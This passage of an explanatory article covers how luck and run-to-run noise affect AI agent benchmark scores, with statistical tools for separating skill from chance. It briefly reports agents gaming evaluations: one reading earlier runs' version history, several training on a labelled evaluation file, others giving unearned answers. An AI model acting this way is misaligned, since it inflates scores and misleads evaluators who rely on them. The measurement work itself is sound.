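# Separating skill from chance in interactive evaluations of AI agents

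## What does it mean for an AI agent to succeed by chance?

AI agents are programs, now mostly built around a language model, that work on a problem over many steps. At each step, the agent issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. Researchers test agents in interactive environments such as code repositories, computer desktops, games and conversations with simulated customers, and report the share of problems that an agent solves. Buyers use these scores to choose between models, researchers to decide which ideas work, and AI developers to help judge whether a model needs stronger safeguards. All of them treat the score as a measure of skill. But an agent can also pass a test through luck, a word that covers such different things as trial and error, a favourable draw and doing nothing at all.

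### An agent at work

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is a program that gives it tools, memory and instructions, carries out the commands it writes and returns the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and scaffold together. Changing the scaffold therefore creates a different agent, even if the model stays the same.

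The environment is whatever the agent acts on. A task (testing theorists say "item") is one scored problem with a defined starting point and success criterion. A run is one complete attempt by one agent at one task. A grader, which may be a program, a second language model or a person, decides whether the run passed, often by checking the state of the environment after the agent finishes. For example, if an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the grader checks whether the database holds a reservation.

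In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) describe two runs of the same agent on the same task, one of which failed and one of which passed. The task came from SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source Python projects, which grades the repaired code with automated tests. The issue asked for a small addition to Django, a framework for building websites, so that programmers could loop directly over a Paginator, the object that splits a long list into pages. The agent was Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, with a minimal scaffold that let it run shell commands. Both runs began with the same instructions, and the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (the word fragments a language model writes one at a time). The 94th token differed, after which the agent went on to search for the Paginator class in one run and to check the Django source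 code in the other. In the first run, it then looked only inside the file where it assumed the class to be, put the new method in the wrong place, broke the file's syntax and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and passed.

The pass and the failure show little more than that the agent's chance of success on this task is above zero and below one. The useful quantity is its success probability, the share of runs it would pass if it repeated the task indefinitely under fixed conditions. Each task has its own success probability, and values between zero and one are common. In *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), about a third of the agent-and-task pairs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, had both passes and failures.

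### Where the randomness comes from

The most familiar source of chance is deliberate random sampling of the model's output. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software running the model draws one. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. High values make the probabilities more even, while values near zero in effect always select the most likely token. The draws use a stream of pseudo-random numbers, and a single number called the seed determines the whole stream. Environments and training can also have their own seeds.

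Runs can differ even at temperature zero, as the two Django runs did. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes the intentional randomness of sampling from implementation randomness, which arises in the system that runs the model and persists when sampling is off.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, traced this second kind to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. If 0.0016 and 0.0027 are added together before 1, the sum rounds up to 1.0078, but if 1 is added to either of them first, the result is 1. The order in which graphics processors (GPUs) add numbers depends on their type, how many share the work and how many requests they process at once. When two candidate tokens have almost equal probabilities, a rounding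 error can swap their ranking, and all later text depends on which one is chosen. Fixing the seed doesn't prevent this, because it fixes the random draws but not the probabilities. Across twelve combinations of these GPU settings, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, even with no sampling. The variation on that test vanished with 32-bit arithmetic.

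The environment also adds variation. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, list slow responses, rate limits and the rules for retries and timeouts among the sources, and observe that most benchmarks do not measure them. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench reset the time, processor and memory limits of its tasks for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than its predecessor. Files left over from one run can also affect the next. Anthropic found that its model Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history of earlier runs. Some environments are random by design, such as games that generate a new map each time. An evaluator who wants to study the model alone can remove these sources of variation, as *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) does with ten simulated tools that always return the same output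 for the same input.

When a task involves a customer, a second language model usually plays that role, and it too samples its replies and makes mistakes. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) quote a simulated customer who gives his name and phone number before the agent asks, so the agent skips a step the task should have tested. They kept the agent fixed and tried seven different models as the customer; the agent's mean score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. They ran each task only once per customer model, so some of that range is noise, though noise alone would rarely produce a fifteen-point gap on 375 tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found a gap of nearly 9 points between two versions of Claude Sonnet in the customer's role. The customer model is one of the "fixed conditions" in the definition of success probability, and a score reported without it is incomplete.

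The last source of chance is the grader. When *Rating Roulette* (2025) had language models judge the same items three times, the most consistent judge on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Automated tests are more consistent, but if a task is vaguely worded, passing them can depend on luck. Anthropic gives the example of a task that asks for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests look in one particular place.

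### Three kinds of luck

Luck can affect a result even when the environment has no random events, so knowing where randomness enters is not enough to tell whether a pass was lucky. *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games* (2020) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, which has no dice or shuffled deck but is still naturally called a game of luck. A game can also involve both luck and skill. *Ludometrics* (2018) classes poker as high in both, chess as high in skill and low in luck, slot machines as low in skill and high in luck, and tic-tac-toe as low in both. A noisy task can therefore still be a good test of skill, provided the evaluator repeats it often enough.

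It helps to distinguish three ways chance can affect an agent evaluation. First, an agent that lacks the skill may pass anyway. Evaluators measure how often this happens with a null agent, a baseline built without the skill, such as a program that does nothing or acts at random. Its success rate on a task, under a stated budget of actions, is the task's chance floor. The floor can be high. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), a do-nothing agent passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The second is run noise, where an agent with part of the skill passes on some runs of the same task and fails on others, as in the Django case. The third is environment luck, where results vary because the environment presents an easy case on some runs and a hard one on others.

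All three can produce the same score. Suppose an agent scores 30% on each of these tasks:

- A panel has ten unlabelled buttons, one of them correct, and the agent has three tries. With nothing to go on, it presses three different buttons at random and finds the correct one in three runs out of ten.
- A program has a bug, which the agent repairs in 30% of runs. A null agent that edits the code at random never repairs it.
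- A game generates a new map for every run, easy 30% of the time and hard otherwise. The agent always solves the easy maps and never the hard ones. A random player solves neither.

If an evaluator repeats each task a thousand times, each should yield about 300 passes, give or take 15 (the standard deviation is √(1000 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 14.5). In all three tasks, every run is an independent event with a pass probability of 0.3 (for the maps, 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0). The three records of passes and failures therefore follow the same distribution, so the evaluator cannot distinguish the tasks by any calculation on those records. Repeating the runs measures how often an agent succeeds, but the evaluator has to change something to learn why.

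| Measurement | Panel | Bug | Maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, 1,000 ordinary runs | about 30% | about 30% | about 30% |
| A null agent, same budget | about 30% | 0% | 0% |
| The agent, repeats on one fixed case | about 30% | about 30% | 100% or 0% |
| The agent, repeats on each of several cases | about 30%, wherever the correct button is | only one case exists | 100% on some maps, 0% on others |

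The null agent does as well on the panel as the agent under test, which shows that success there doesn't require skill. When the agent is run repeatedly on one fixed map, its score moves to 0% or 100%, which shows that the variation came from the map generator. An evaluator who happened to fix an easy map would report a perfect agent, so the runs need to be repeated on several maps to show that the 30% was the share of easy maps. On the bug, the agent still succeeds 30% of the time when the case is fixed, and the null agent cannot match that rate. The remaining explanation is that the agent is partly competent and its results vary from run to run.

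The panel does not show that a language model's habits can also produce consistent results. An agent that always pressed the three leftmost buttons would pass every run or none for as long as the correct button stayed in the same place, and its results would look just like those of the agent on a fixed map. Consistent success on some cases therefore does not prove skill on those cases, and the evaluator still needs the null agent.

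The cause of a 30% score matters because it affects how the results would change with a different task or more attempts. With a hundred buttons instead of ten, the panel score falls to 3%. Ten independent attempts at the bug have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of producing at least one repair. On a hard map, the agent fails however many times it tries. Actual tasks mix the three kinds of luck. An agent that solves 65% of the easy maps and 15% of the hard ones would also score 30% under this generator (0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.15), and some of that 15% might come from the chance floor.

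### Why exploration is not luck

Agents solve many interactive tasks by trial and error. When an agent succeeds after a string of failed attempts, whether it was lucky depends on how it chose its attempts. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) repeats a distinction that the computer scientist Sebastian Thrun drew in 1992 between undirected exploration, in which an agent picks actions at random, and directed exploration, in which it uses the information it has gathered so far. For example, a newcomer to a city who occasionally walks into a random restaurant is exploring in an undirected way, while one who favours the restaurants she knows least about is exploring in a directed way.

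Random and directed exploration can produce very different results. In *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments*, Thrun and Moller had a simulated robot learn by trial and error to reach a goal behind an obstacle, with one good path on each side. Under random exploration, the robot crashed in 9,993 of 10,000 training runs, and the resulting controller found no path. When the robot instead combined goal-seeking with visits to places where it expected its model of the room to be least accurate, it crashed in 4,000 of 15,000 runs and found both paths.

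Adding arrows to the button panel lets us measure skill. Suppose the ten buttons are in a row and every wrong button lights an arrow pointing towards the correct one. An agent that uses the arrows to halve the field with each press reaches seven of the ten positions within three presses, so it passes 70% of runs. An agent that ignores the arrows still passes 30%. The 40-point difference comes entirely from skill in deciding where to press. On the original panel, without arrows, the only skill is not pressing the same button twice. That adds about three points, since an agent that forgets its earlier presses passes 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of runs.

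Even the agent that follows the arrows fails three times in ten. Similarly, Mustahsan and colleagues argue that inconsistent results alone do not mean a benchmark is flawed, because some tasks inherently require exploration.

Language models have not always explored well. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models a fixed number of queries to find the best reward in a hidden tree, where some branches give high rewards early and then stop improving. With 36 queries, GPT-5 found 58% of the maximum reward, while a baseline of a few lines of code found 94%. GPT-5 is an old model by now, so the gap is weak evidence about current agents. The baseline picks its next node at random, with better odds for nodes whose parent had a high reward, which shows that a method can use random draws and still favor promising options. Intending to explore is not enough. *LLM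 sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) used a language model to rate how much reasoning models intended to explore, and compared the ratings with how novel their chosen actions were. The correlation was zero on two measures and weakly positive on a third.

Some benchmarks now score exploration directly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which an agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. Blind trying therefore lowers the score even when it eventually works. In a benchmark that records only pass or fail, an agent that succeeds on its twentieth try should be compared with an undirected agent that also gets twenty tries.

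## Does an identical rerun give the same result?

A single run cannot show how likely an agent is to succeed at a task, so the simplest check on a benchmark result is to run the same agent on the same tasks again. Test-retest reliability is how closely the two sets of results agree. For individual tasks, this means whether the agent passes the same ones in both runs. Overall scores can also be compared, to see whether an agent that scored 60% in the first run scores about 60% in the second and still ranks above its rivals.

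Total scores can be very stable across reruns even when the results of individual tasks change. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), the scores from one seed correlated at 0.98 or higher with those from another, but only 79% of individual tests had the same verdict with all three seeds. When a score combines many tasks, those that newly fail on a rerun roughly balance those that newly pass. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering design, therefore reports the variation between whole runs separately from the variation within tasks.

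A high correlation across a mixed field of agents doesn't guarantee that their order will hold either, because agents with similar scores can change places in a rerun. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), eight agents tried to make programs run faster, with three runs per task. The leader scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2% in the three rounds and came first every time, since even its worst round beat the runner-up's best (32.1%). The agents in third and fourth place changed places, as did those in fifth to seventh, whose averages were within three points of each other. Of the 28 pairs of agents, two or three changed order between any two rounds.

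### pass@k and pass^k

Evaluators who repeat each task often report two numbers beside the average success rate. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. For a single task with success probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

A benchmark's figure is the average over its tasks. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate, which researchers call pass@1.

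The evaluator doesn't know p, and putting the observed success rate into these formulas gives the wrong answer on average. Suppose an agent passes 3 of 10 runs. Squaring 0.3 suggests a 9% chance of two passes in a row. But ten runs contain 45 different pairs, and only 3 of those pairs consist of two passes, which is 6.7%. Squaring gives too high a figure because it also pairs each run with itself. The standard estimates count sets of different runs instead. If an agent has made m runs of each task and passed c of them, then

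pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs out of a.

The gap between the two numbers carries information that the average lacks. Imagine two agents that both score 50%. One has an even chance on every task, while the other always passes half the tasks and never passes the rest. With five runs per task, the first has a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3%. The second has 50% for both. (What a high pass@k proves about an agent's ability is a separate question, since extra attempts also give luck more chances.)

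### Sixty thousand runs of one benchmark

The two Django runs come from the largest of these rerun experiments. Bjarnason and colleagues combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve configurations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. The gap between a configuration's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

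The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Two of the six configurations at temperature zero had standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.2 points, although the paper's abstract puts the figure above 1.5 even at temperature zero.

Turning off random sampling by setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the standard deviation in any configuration. Of the four configurations that paired Qwen3-32B or Devstral-2 with R2E-Gym or a minimal scaffold, three had a clearly larger standard deviation at temperature zero.

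R2E-Gym is the more elaborate of the two scaffolds. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the increases may be noise. But setting the temperature to zero sometimes changed the average score substantially. In R2E-Gym, it lowered the score of DeepSWE, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding, from 34.4% to 19.2% without making the model's results more consistent.

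For DeepSWE in the minimal scaffold, two runs typically first differed at the 5th token with sampling on and at the 56th token at temperature zero. In both cases, at least 99% of the run remained, so the two could diverge further.

Bjarnason and colleagues also worked out how many runs it takes to tell two agents apart. If σ is the standard deviation of a score from run to run and Δ is the true difference between the agents, each agent needs about

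n = 16 (σ / Δ)²

runs of the whole benchmark. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With the median σ of 1.5 points, a 2-point gain takes 9 runs per agent and a 1-point gain takes 36. For the 1-point gain, the figure falls to 8 runs with the smallest σ they observed and rises to 51 with the largest. A paper that reports a 2-point improvement from one run of each agent has therefore shown very little. Even 36 runs only establish that one agent is better on these 500 tasks, and whether its lead would carry over to other tasks depends on how much agents' results vary from task to task.

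### Why recorded passes do worse on a rerun

DeepSWE's score of 34.4% in R2E-Gym corresponds to 172 of 500 tasks. The standard deviation of 1.5 points allows a rough estimate of how many of those 172 it would pass again.

A task with success probability p adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of passes. If the tasks vary independently, the variance of the score is the average of p(1 − p) divided by the number of tasks. With 500 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.015, that average is 500 × 0.015², or about 0.11. The chance of passing a task twice is p², which equals p − p(1 − p). Since p averages 0.344, p² averages 0.344 − 0.11 ≈ 0.23. About two thirds of the passed tasks (0.23 / 0.344) would therefore pass again.

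The standard deviation is the weak point, because with ten runs the 95% interval around 1.5 points is about 1.0 to 2.7. That interval is compatible with any repeat rate from 34% (the value if all tasks were equally hard) to 85%.

The pass@5 and pass^5 figures are a better check because they use each task's results separately. Bjarnason and colleagues give 52.9% and 15.5% for this configuration. The difference, 37.4%, is the chance that five runs of a task include both passes and failures. If s = p(1 − p), that chance is exactly 5s(1 − s) for each task. For it to average 37.4%, the average of s must lie between 0.081 (if s is the same for every task) and 0.100 (if every s is either zero or its maximum of 0.25). The repeat rate is then between 71% and 76%, a little above the first estimate. The corresponding standard deviation would be 1.3 to 1.4 points, well within the error of the observed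 1.5.

Of the 172 tasks that DeepSWE passes in one run, it would fail 40 to 50 in an identical rerun, and it would pass about as many of the tasks it had failed. The results would change for 80 to 100 tasks, but the total number passed typically changes by only about ten.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The passed tasks include some the agent is good at and some where it got lucky, and the luck doesn't carry over to the rerun. The failed tasks improved by an equal amount, which shows that the agent has not got worse. The effect misleads evaluators who rerun only some of the tasks. Rerunning DeepSWE's 328 failures and counting any new passes would raise its score by 8 to 10 points with no change in the agent.

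Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in existing results in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*. They compared each of 180 Terminal-Bench passes by five recent agents with the same agent's other four runs on the same task. In 68 cases, at least one of the other runs failed. This was true of 21 of the 43 passes by Claude Fable 5.1.

They also repeated 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks with partial credit. Where a recorded pass proved unstable, the repeats scored 0.12 to 0.31 lower on average, depending on the agent. Selecting such tasks nearly guarantees a drop, because a recorded pass can hardly score higher on a repeat. The average change over all tasks is more informative, and it was close to zero for every agent because gains on recorded failures offset the losses.

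Counts of unstable tasks also depend on the number of repeats. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) labels a task "consistently solved" if the agent passes every run, and compares two versions of an agent by counting the tasks that gain or lose the label. This works well when both versions make the same number of runs. But a task with a success probability of 0.9 has a 73% chance of getting the label with three runs and a 35% chance with ten, so the same agent may look reliable in a three-run study and erratic in a ten-run study.

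### Ranking agents and choosing a result

Many teams have one job and want to know which agent to give it to, so they can't average out luck over 500 tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied that situation in *Identical Runs, Different Results* by giving agents the same job hundreds of times. Each agent received a working program that predicts which US flights will leave late, and had to improve it. The researchers then scored the finished program on a million flights the agent had never seen. The score was the AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one.

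The main experiment covered six agents, each pairing one of three scaffolds with one of two models, and each agent ran 52 times. Excluding runs that broke the rules, the agents' average AUCs ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. The typical standard deviation between identical runs of a single agent was 0.0107, which is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest agent averages.

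Comparisons based on a few runs were unreliable under these conditions. When the researchers compared two scaffolds on the same model by the average of three runs each, the weaker one scored higher in 28% to 44% of all possible draws, while a coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time. The 28% figure follows from the widest gap between two scaffolds on one model, which was 0.0053, and the standard deviation of the difference between two three-run averages, which is about 0.009. By the same formula as before, separating the scaffolds would take 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model.

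Noise this large can hide even a well-established difference. In another experiment, a larger model beat a smaller one by 0.0091 on average, seven times the standard error, but a team that ran each model once would still have preferred the smaller one 28% of the time.

A few runs did help produce a better program, however. If a team makes three attempts, discards any that break the rules and keeps the program that does best on its own evaluation data, the median AUC of that program is 0.7493, compared with 0.7412 for a single attempt. This gain of 0.0081 is almost as large as the gap between the best and worst agents. Ten attempts raise the median to 0.7548.

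Choosing a program is easier than ranking the agents because the programs to choose from already exist. The team can test them on as many flights as it likes, and the scoring error here was about a twentieth of the variation between runs. To rank the agents, the team would need to know the average quality of all the programs each agent might write, and each run produces only one.

A team that picked the highest-scoring run without reading the code would probably have picked one that broke the rules on data. Ten of the 312 runs did so, for example by training on the labelled evaluation file, and the seven highest scores in the experiment all came from those ten. The advantage of three attempts over one also depended on the test period, shrinking from 0.0081 to 0.0022 on flights from the following year.

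These results come from one task and a few open-weight models, so the run counts are no guide to other tasks. The difference between choosing and ranking should hold wherever a team can check a finished result accurately.

### Why some agents repeat themselves

Some agents are less erratic. In *CUA-Speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with five seeds on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work in ordinary applications. The agent fully completed 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs, and six in none.

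The agent's steps varied more than its results. When cleaning up film titles in a spreadsheet, it earned full marks in all five runs but took 7, 6, 5, 6 and 2 batches of actions. In the longest run it entered formulas row by row, and in the shortest it filled the whole column at once. An agent can take a different route on every run and still be reliable, as long as it recovers from its detours.

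*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) found much less consistency. Its benchmark has 16 programming scenarios, each with a neutral and a bad-tempered simulated user, which makes 32 cases. The researchers ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, five times. It passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. The researchers had chosen a mid-range model because they expected it to expose the variation.

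How much a pass-or-fail result varies between identical reruns depends on the agent's probability of success, p. The variance of a single result is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half, so results are noisiest on tasks at the edge of what the agent can do. The variance falls to 0.09 when p is 0.9 and to about 0.01 when p is 0.99. It also falls as p approaches zero, so the results of an agent that fails every task are as repeatable as those of an agent that passes every task.

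The table uses the pass counts from these studies to compare them on two measures that don't depend on the number of runs: the chance that a task passed in one run is passed in another, and the chance that two runs of the same task have the same result.

| Agent and benchmark | Average pass rate | Passed tasks that pass again | Tasks with the same verdict twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE in R2E-Gym, SWE-Bench-Verified | 34% | 71–76% | 80–84% |
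| Devstral-2 in the minimal scaffold, SWE-Bench-Verified | 64% | 89–91% | 86–88% |
| GLM-5.1, AgentLens | 73% | 82% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OSWorld | 87% | 99% | 98% |

An agent's repeatability does not depend only on its average pass rate. GLM-5.1 had a higher pass rate than Devstral-2 but repeated fewer of its passes, because more of its cases lay in the middle range. GLM-5.1's figures are also the least certain in the table because they come from only 32 cases.

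The standard deviation of the overall score would have given a different impression. For GPT-6 Astra it was 1.8 points, as large as for the noisiest configuration on SWE-Bench-Verified, even though four of its five runs had the same score. The fifth run missed two more tasks, which lowered the score by four points because the benchmark has only 50 tasks. GLM-5.1, with half its cases unstable, had a standard deviation of only 0.9 points on the AgentLens quality index. The index averages the pass rate with five ratings from a language-model judge, and those ratings varied less. A small standard deviation can therefore come from averaging over many tasks or several measures, so an evaluator who wants to know whether tasks repeat needs to compare the results for each task.

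GPT-6 Astra's consistency is also specific to this benchmark and setup. At the same reasoning effort, it scored 68% on OSWorld 2.0, which has longer tasks. That score leaves more room for tasks that pass in some runs and fail in others. On the original 50 tasks, a faster connection to the desktop reduced the number with identical scores in all five runs from 48 to 45. With the faster connection, screenshots sometimes reached the agent before the application had responded to its last action.

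### When the rerun is not identical

A rerun repeats both the agent's work and the grading, and either can change the score. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the variation from grading separately, on a benchmark where a language model judges each run. Across three complete reruns, scores had a standard deviation of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. When the judge graded one fixed set of each model's runs three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79 points. Three repeats are too few to separate the two sources precisely, and Kimi's scores even seem to vary more from grading alone than from rerunning and grading together. But much of the agents' apparent inconsistency may have come from the judge, and evaluators can check this by regrading saved runs, without running the agents again.

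The model can also change between test and retest. Most evaluators reach models through a company's servers, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out that the software build, load and routing behind a model's name can change at any time. They fixed everything they could, including the version of each scaffold, but had no record of which build served their requests.

The larger and smaller models were run on consecutive days, so any overnight change on the servers would have looked like a difference between the models. The results showed no sign of such a change. The first and second halves of the larger model's runs had the same average to four decimal places, and an earlier test in which both models ran on the same day showed a gain of similar size. An evaluator can alternate the two agents' runs so that any server change affects both. Comparing a new agent with a rival's score from months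 ago lacks this protection.

Reliability estimates can also fail to repeat. Sediqin and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two rounds with the same settings and five runs per task. In one round, 25% of 87 tasks moved between pass, partial success and failure. In the other, 46% of a 50-task subset did. The researchers conclude that five runs give only a sample of a task's stability and that more runs would make the estimate more precise. A change in the hosted model could also have contributed to the difference.

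### Repeatable but unearned

Perfect agreement between test and retest would show only that there is no run noise. For instance, an agent that does nothing on τ-bench would pass the same airline tasks on every rerun, as long as the grader is consistent.

Language models can also be consistent and still have unearned passes. On Agents' Last Exam, Sediqin and colleagues checked whether the correct values in an agent's answer came from anything it had computed or legitimately read during the run. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most repeatable of the five agents, as only 18% of its tasks changed category between runs. It also had the most unearned results, at 49 of 97 runs, and the researchers confirmed all 49 by hand. Claude Opus 5 was slightly less repeatable, at 22%, but had only 10 unearned results.

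On Terminal-Bench, the pattern for GPT-5.6 Sol reversed. None of its 19 recorded passes failed the check on where the answer came from, but 11 were unstable across runs. Terminal-Bench grades the final state of a computer, often including working code, so an agent has fewer answer values it could supply without doing the work. The check would still miss code written only to satisfy the tests. Repeated runs alone would have made the agent look erratic on Terminal-Bench and dependable on the other benchmark, where half its results were unearned.

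## How much of the spread in scores comes from agents, tasks and runs?

Rerunning an agent on the same tasks shows how much its score depends on the particular run. The choice of tasks is also partly chance, since a benchmark's makers could have picked others. To judge how far to trust one agent's lead over another, an evaluator therefore has to split the variation in scores between agents, tasks and runs. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues published a method for this, called generalizability theory, in 1972, and Robert Brennan's 2001 textbook gives a later account. Researchers have long used the method for test scores and for ratings by human judges.

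### Splitting a result into its parts

Generalizability theory treats every result as a sum:

result = overall mean + agent + task + agent × task + run noise

The agent term is how far an agent's average lies above or below the overall mean, and the task term is how much easier or harder a task is for every agent. The agent × task term (the interaction) covers an agent's particular strengths, such as doing unusually well on database work. Each of these terms has a variance, called a variance component, and so does run noise. The components add up to the total variance of a single result.

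The spread of the agents' averages overstates the agent component. Even two equally good agents will have slightly different averages, because each average still contains some run noise. The estimators subtract this remainder. Suppose that a agents each attempt t tasks r times. The evaluator first computes four mean squares:

- MS(run) is the variance among repeated runs of one agent on one task, averaged over all agent-and-task pairs.
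- MS(agent × task) is r times the variance of the pairs' averages that remains after allowing for each agent's ability and each task's difficulty.
- MS(agent) is t × r times the variance of the agents' averages.
- MS(task) is a × r times the variance of the tasks' averages.

The components are then

run noise = MS(run)

agent × task = [MS(agent × task) − MS(run)] / r

agent = [MS(agent) − MS(agent × task)] / (t × r)

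task = [MS(task) − MS(agent × task)] / (a × r)

A negative estimate counts as zero. With only one run per pair, MS(run) cannot be computed, so the evaluator cannot separate run noise from the interaction.

Once the components are known, they also predict how precise a larger or smaller evaluation would be. If each agent makes n runs of each of m tasks, the error variance of its average, relative to rivals on the same tasks, is

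error variance = (agent × task) / m + (run noise) / (m × n)

Adding tasks shrinks both parts of the error, while adding runs shrinks only the second. The error doesn't include the task component because a hard task lowers every agent's score alike. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on the theory, Kishore (2026) calls this relative error and distinguishes it from absolute error, which also includes the task component divided by m. Absolute error matters when the claim is about the score itself, for example that an agent solves 60% of tasks of a certain kind. If the claim covers only the tasks in the benchmark, both task terms drop out, leaving only run noise.

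### Seeds, maps and evaluation noise in a small game

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) used neural networks small enough to train and test many times. They played XLand-MiniGrid, a game where an agent has 32 steps to pick up a red ball on a small grid and sees only the part in front of it. The study compared an LSTM, which carries a memory from step to step, with an MLP, which reacts only to what it currently sees. It trained each architecture with 30 seeds, making 60 agents. Each agent played 64 test maps once, then three more times with new random draws for its actions.

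The LSTM agents succeeded in 84.0% of games and the MLP agents in 58.9%. In 30 comparisons between agents with the same training seed, the LSTM agent did better in 29 and tied in one.

In this study the training seed takes the place of the agent in the formulas, and the map takes the place of the task. The components for the MLP were:

| Source | Variance in one game | Variance in a score over 64 shared maps |
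|---|---|---|
| Training seed | 0.0032 | 0.0032 (58%) |
| Map | 0.0911 | cancels |
| Seed × map | 0.0184 | 0.0003 (5%) |
| Evaluation noise | 0.1313 | 0.0021 (37%) |

In a single game, the training seed accounts for about 1% of the variance and evaluation noise for more than half. Averaging over 64 maps divides the noise by 64 but leaves the seed component unchanged, so the seed becomes the largest source of variance. A small agent component in single results is therefore no reason to distrust an average over many tasks. Evaluation noise made up 16% of the variance between seeds for the LSTM and 25% of the corresponding variance for the gap between the two architectures.

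These components determine how many seeds a comparison needs. Detecting a true gap δ with 80% probability, as in the rerun formula, takes about 7.85 × V / δ² seeds, where V is the variance of the gap from one seed to the next. For final success, V is about 0.0134, so detecting a 10-point gap takes 11 seeds. Evaluating each agent three times instead of once lowers this only to 9, because most of V is real variation between trained agents, which more evaluations cannot remove.

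The number of maps limits the precision of claims about new maps. The map component adds 0.0911 / 64 to the variance of the MLP's score, which alone gives a 95% interval of about ±7 points, however many seeds are run. Narrowing it to ±5 points would take at least 140 maps.

The 25-point gap passed all of these checks, but most of it had little to do with remembering the map. Episodes end after 32 steps and the reward shrinks with time, so it helps to know the step number, which a network with memory can track by counting. Reveron-Fonseca gave a memory-free network of the LSTM's size the step number as an extra input. On new maps it succeeded in 91.7% of games, compared with 65.1% without the step number and 95.0% for the LSTM. Variance components can show that a difference between agents is larger than the noise, but finding which skill produced it requires an experiment like this one.

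### Cutting a score into pass or fail

Researchers often use a learning curve to classify an agent as having "acquired" a task or not. Here, an agent acquired the task if it succeeded on at least 75% of 32 validation maps at two checks in a row. By this rule, 26 of the 30 LSTM agents and none of the MLP agents acquired the task. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved agents with new random draws, the classification changed for 8 of the LSTM agents.

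Evaluation noise made up 76% of the variance in the verdict on whether an agent acquired the task, compared with 16% of the variance in the same agents' final success. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of agents that acquire the task would take 93 seeds, while detecting a 10-point difference in final success would take 11. Repeated evaluations help more with the acquisition verdict, where evaluating each agent three times reduces the seeds needed from 93 to 46. The 76% estimate is uncertain, as the data are compatible with noise accounting for all of the variance in the verdict.

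A cut-off adds noise because it separates scores of 74% and 76% but treats 76% and 100% as the same. Two evaluations of the same LSTM agents had a correlation of 0.81, which means about 19% noise. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the cut-off is at the median, the pass/fail verdicts have a correlation of (2/π) × arcsin(0.81) ≈ 0.60. The noise share roughly doubles to 40% with no change in the agents or the games. The smaller set of 32 maps and a cut-off that most of the agents cleared probably account for much of the remaining difference.

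The comparison of 93 seeds with 11 slightly understates how useful the verdict can be, though, because a threshold can also widen a gap. These two architectures fell on opposite sides of the 75% threshold, so a 25-point gap in success became an 87-point gap in acquisition. A handful of seeds would have been enough to detect either gap. If both architectures had fallen on the same side, the verdict would have shown little or no difference between them.

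Language-model agents show a similar pattern. In the five AgentLens runs by Podivilov and colleagues, the pass-or-fail check accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the quality index, more than all the judge's ratings combined. An evaluator who needs a verdict can reduce the noise by averaging the underlying scores before applying the pass-or-fail threshold.

### What the intraclass correlation measures

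For a single agent the decomposition is simpler. There is no agent component, and the two task terms merge into one variance between tasks. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total that lies between tasks:

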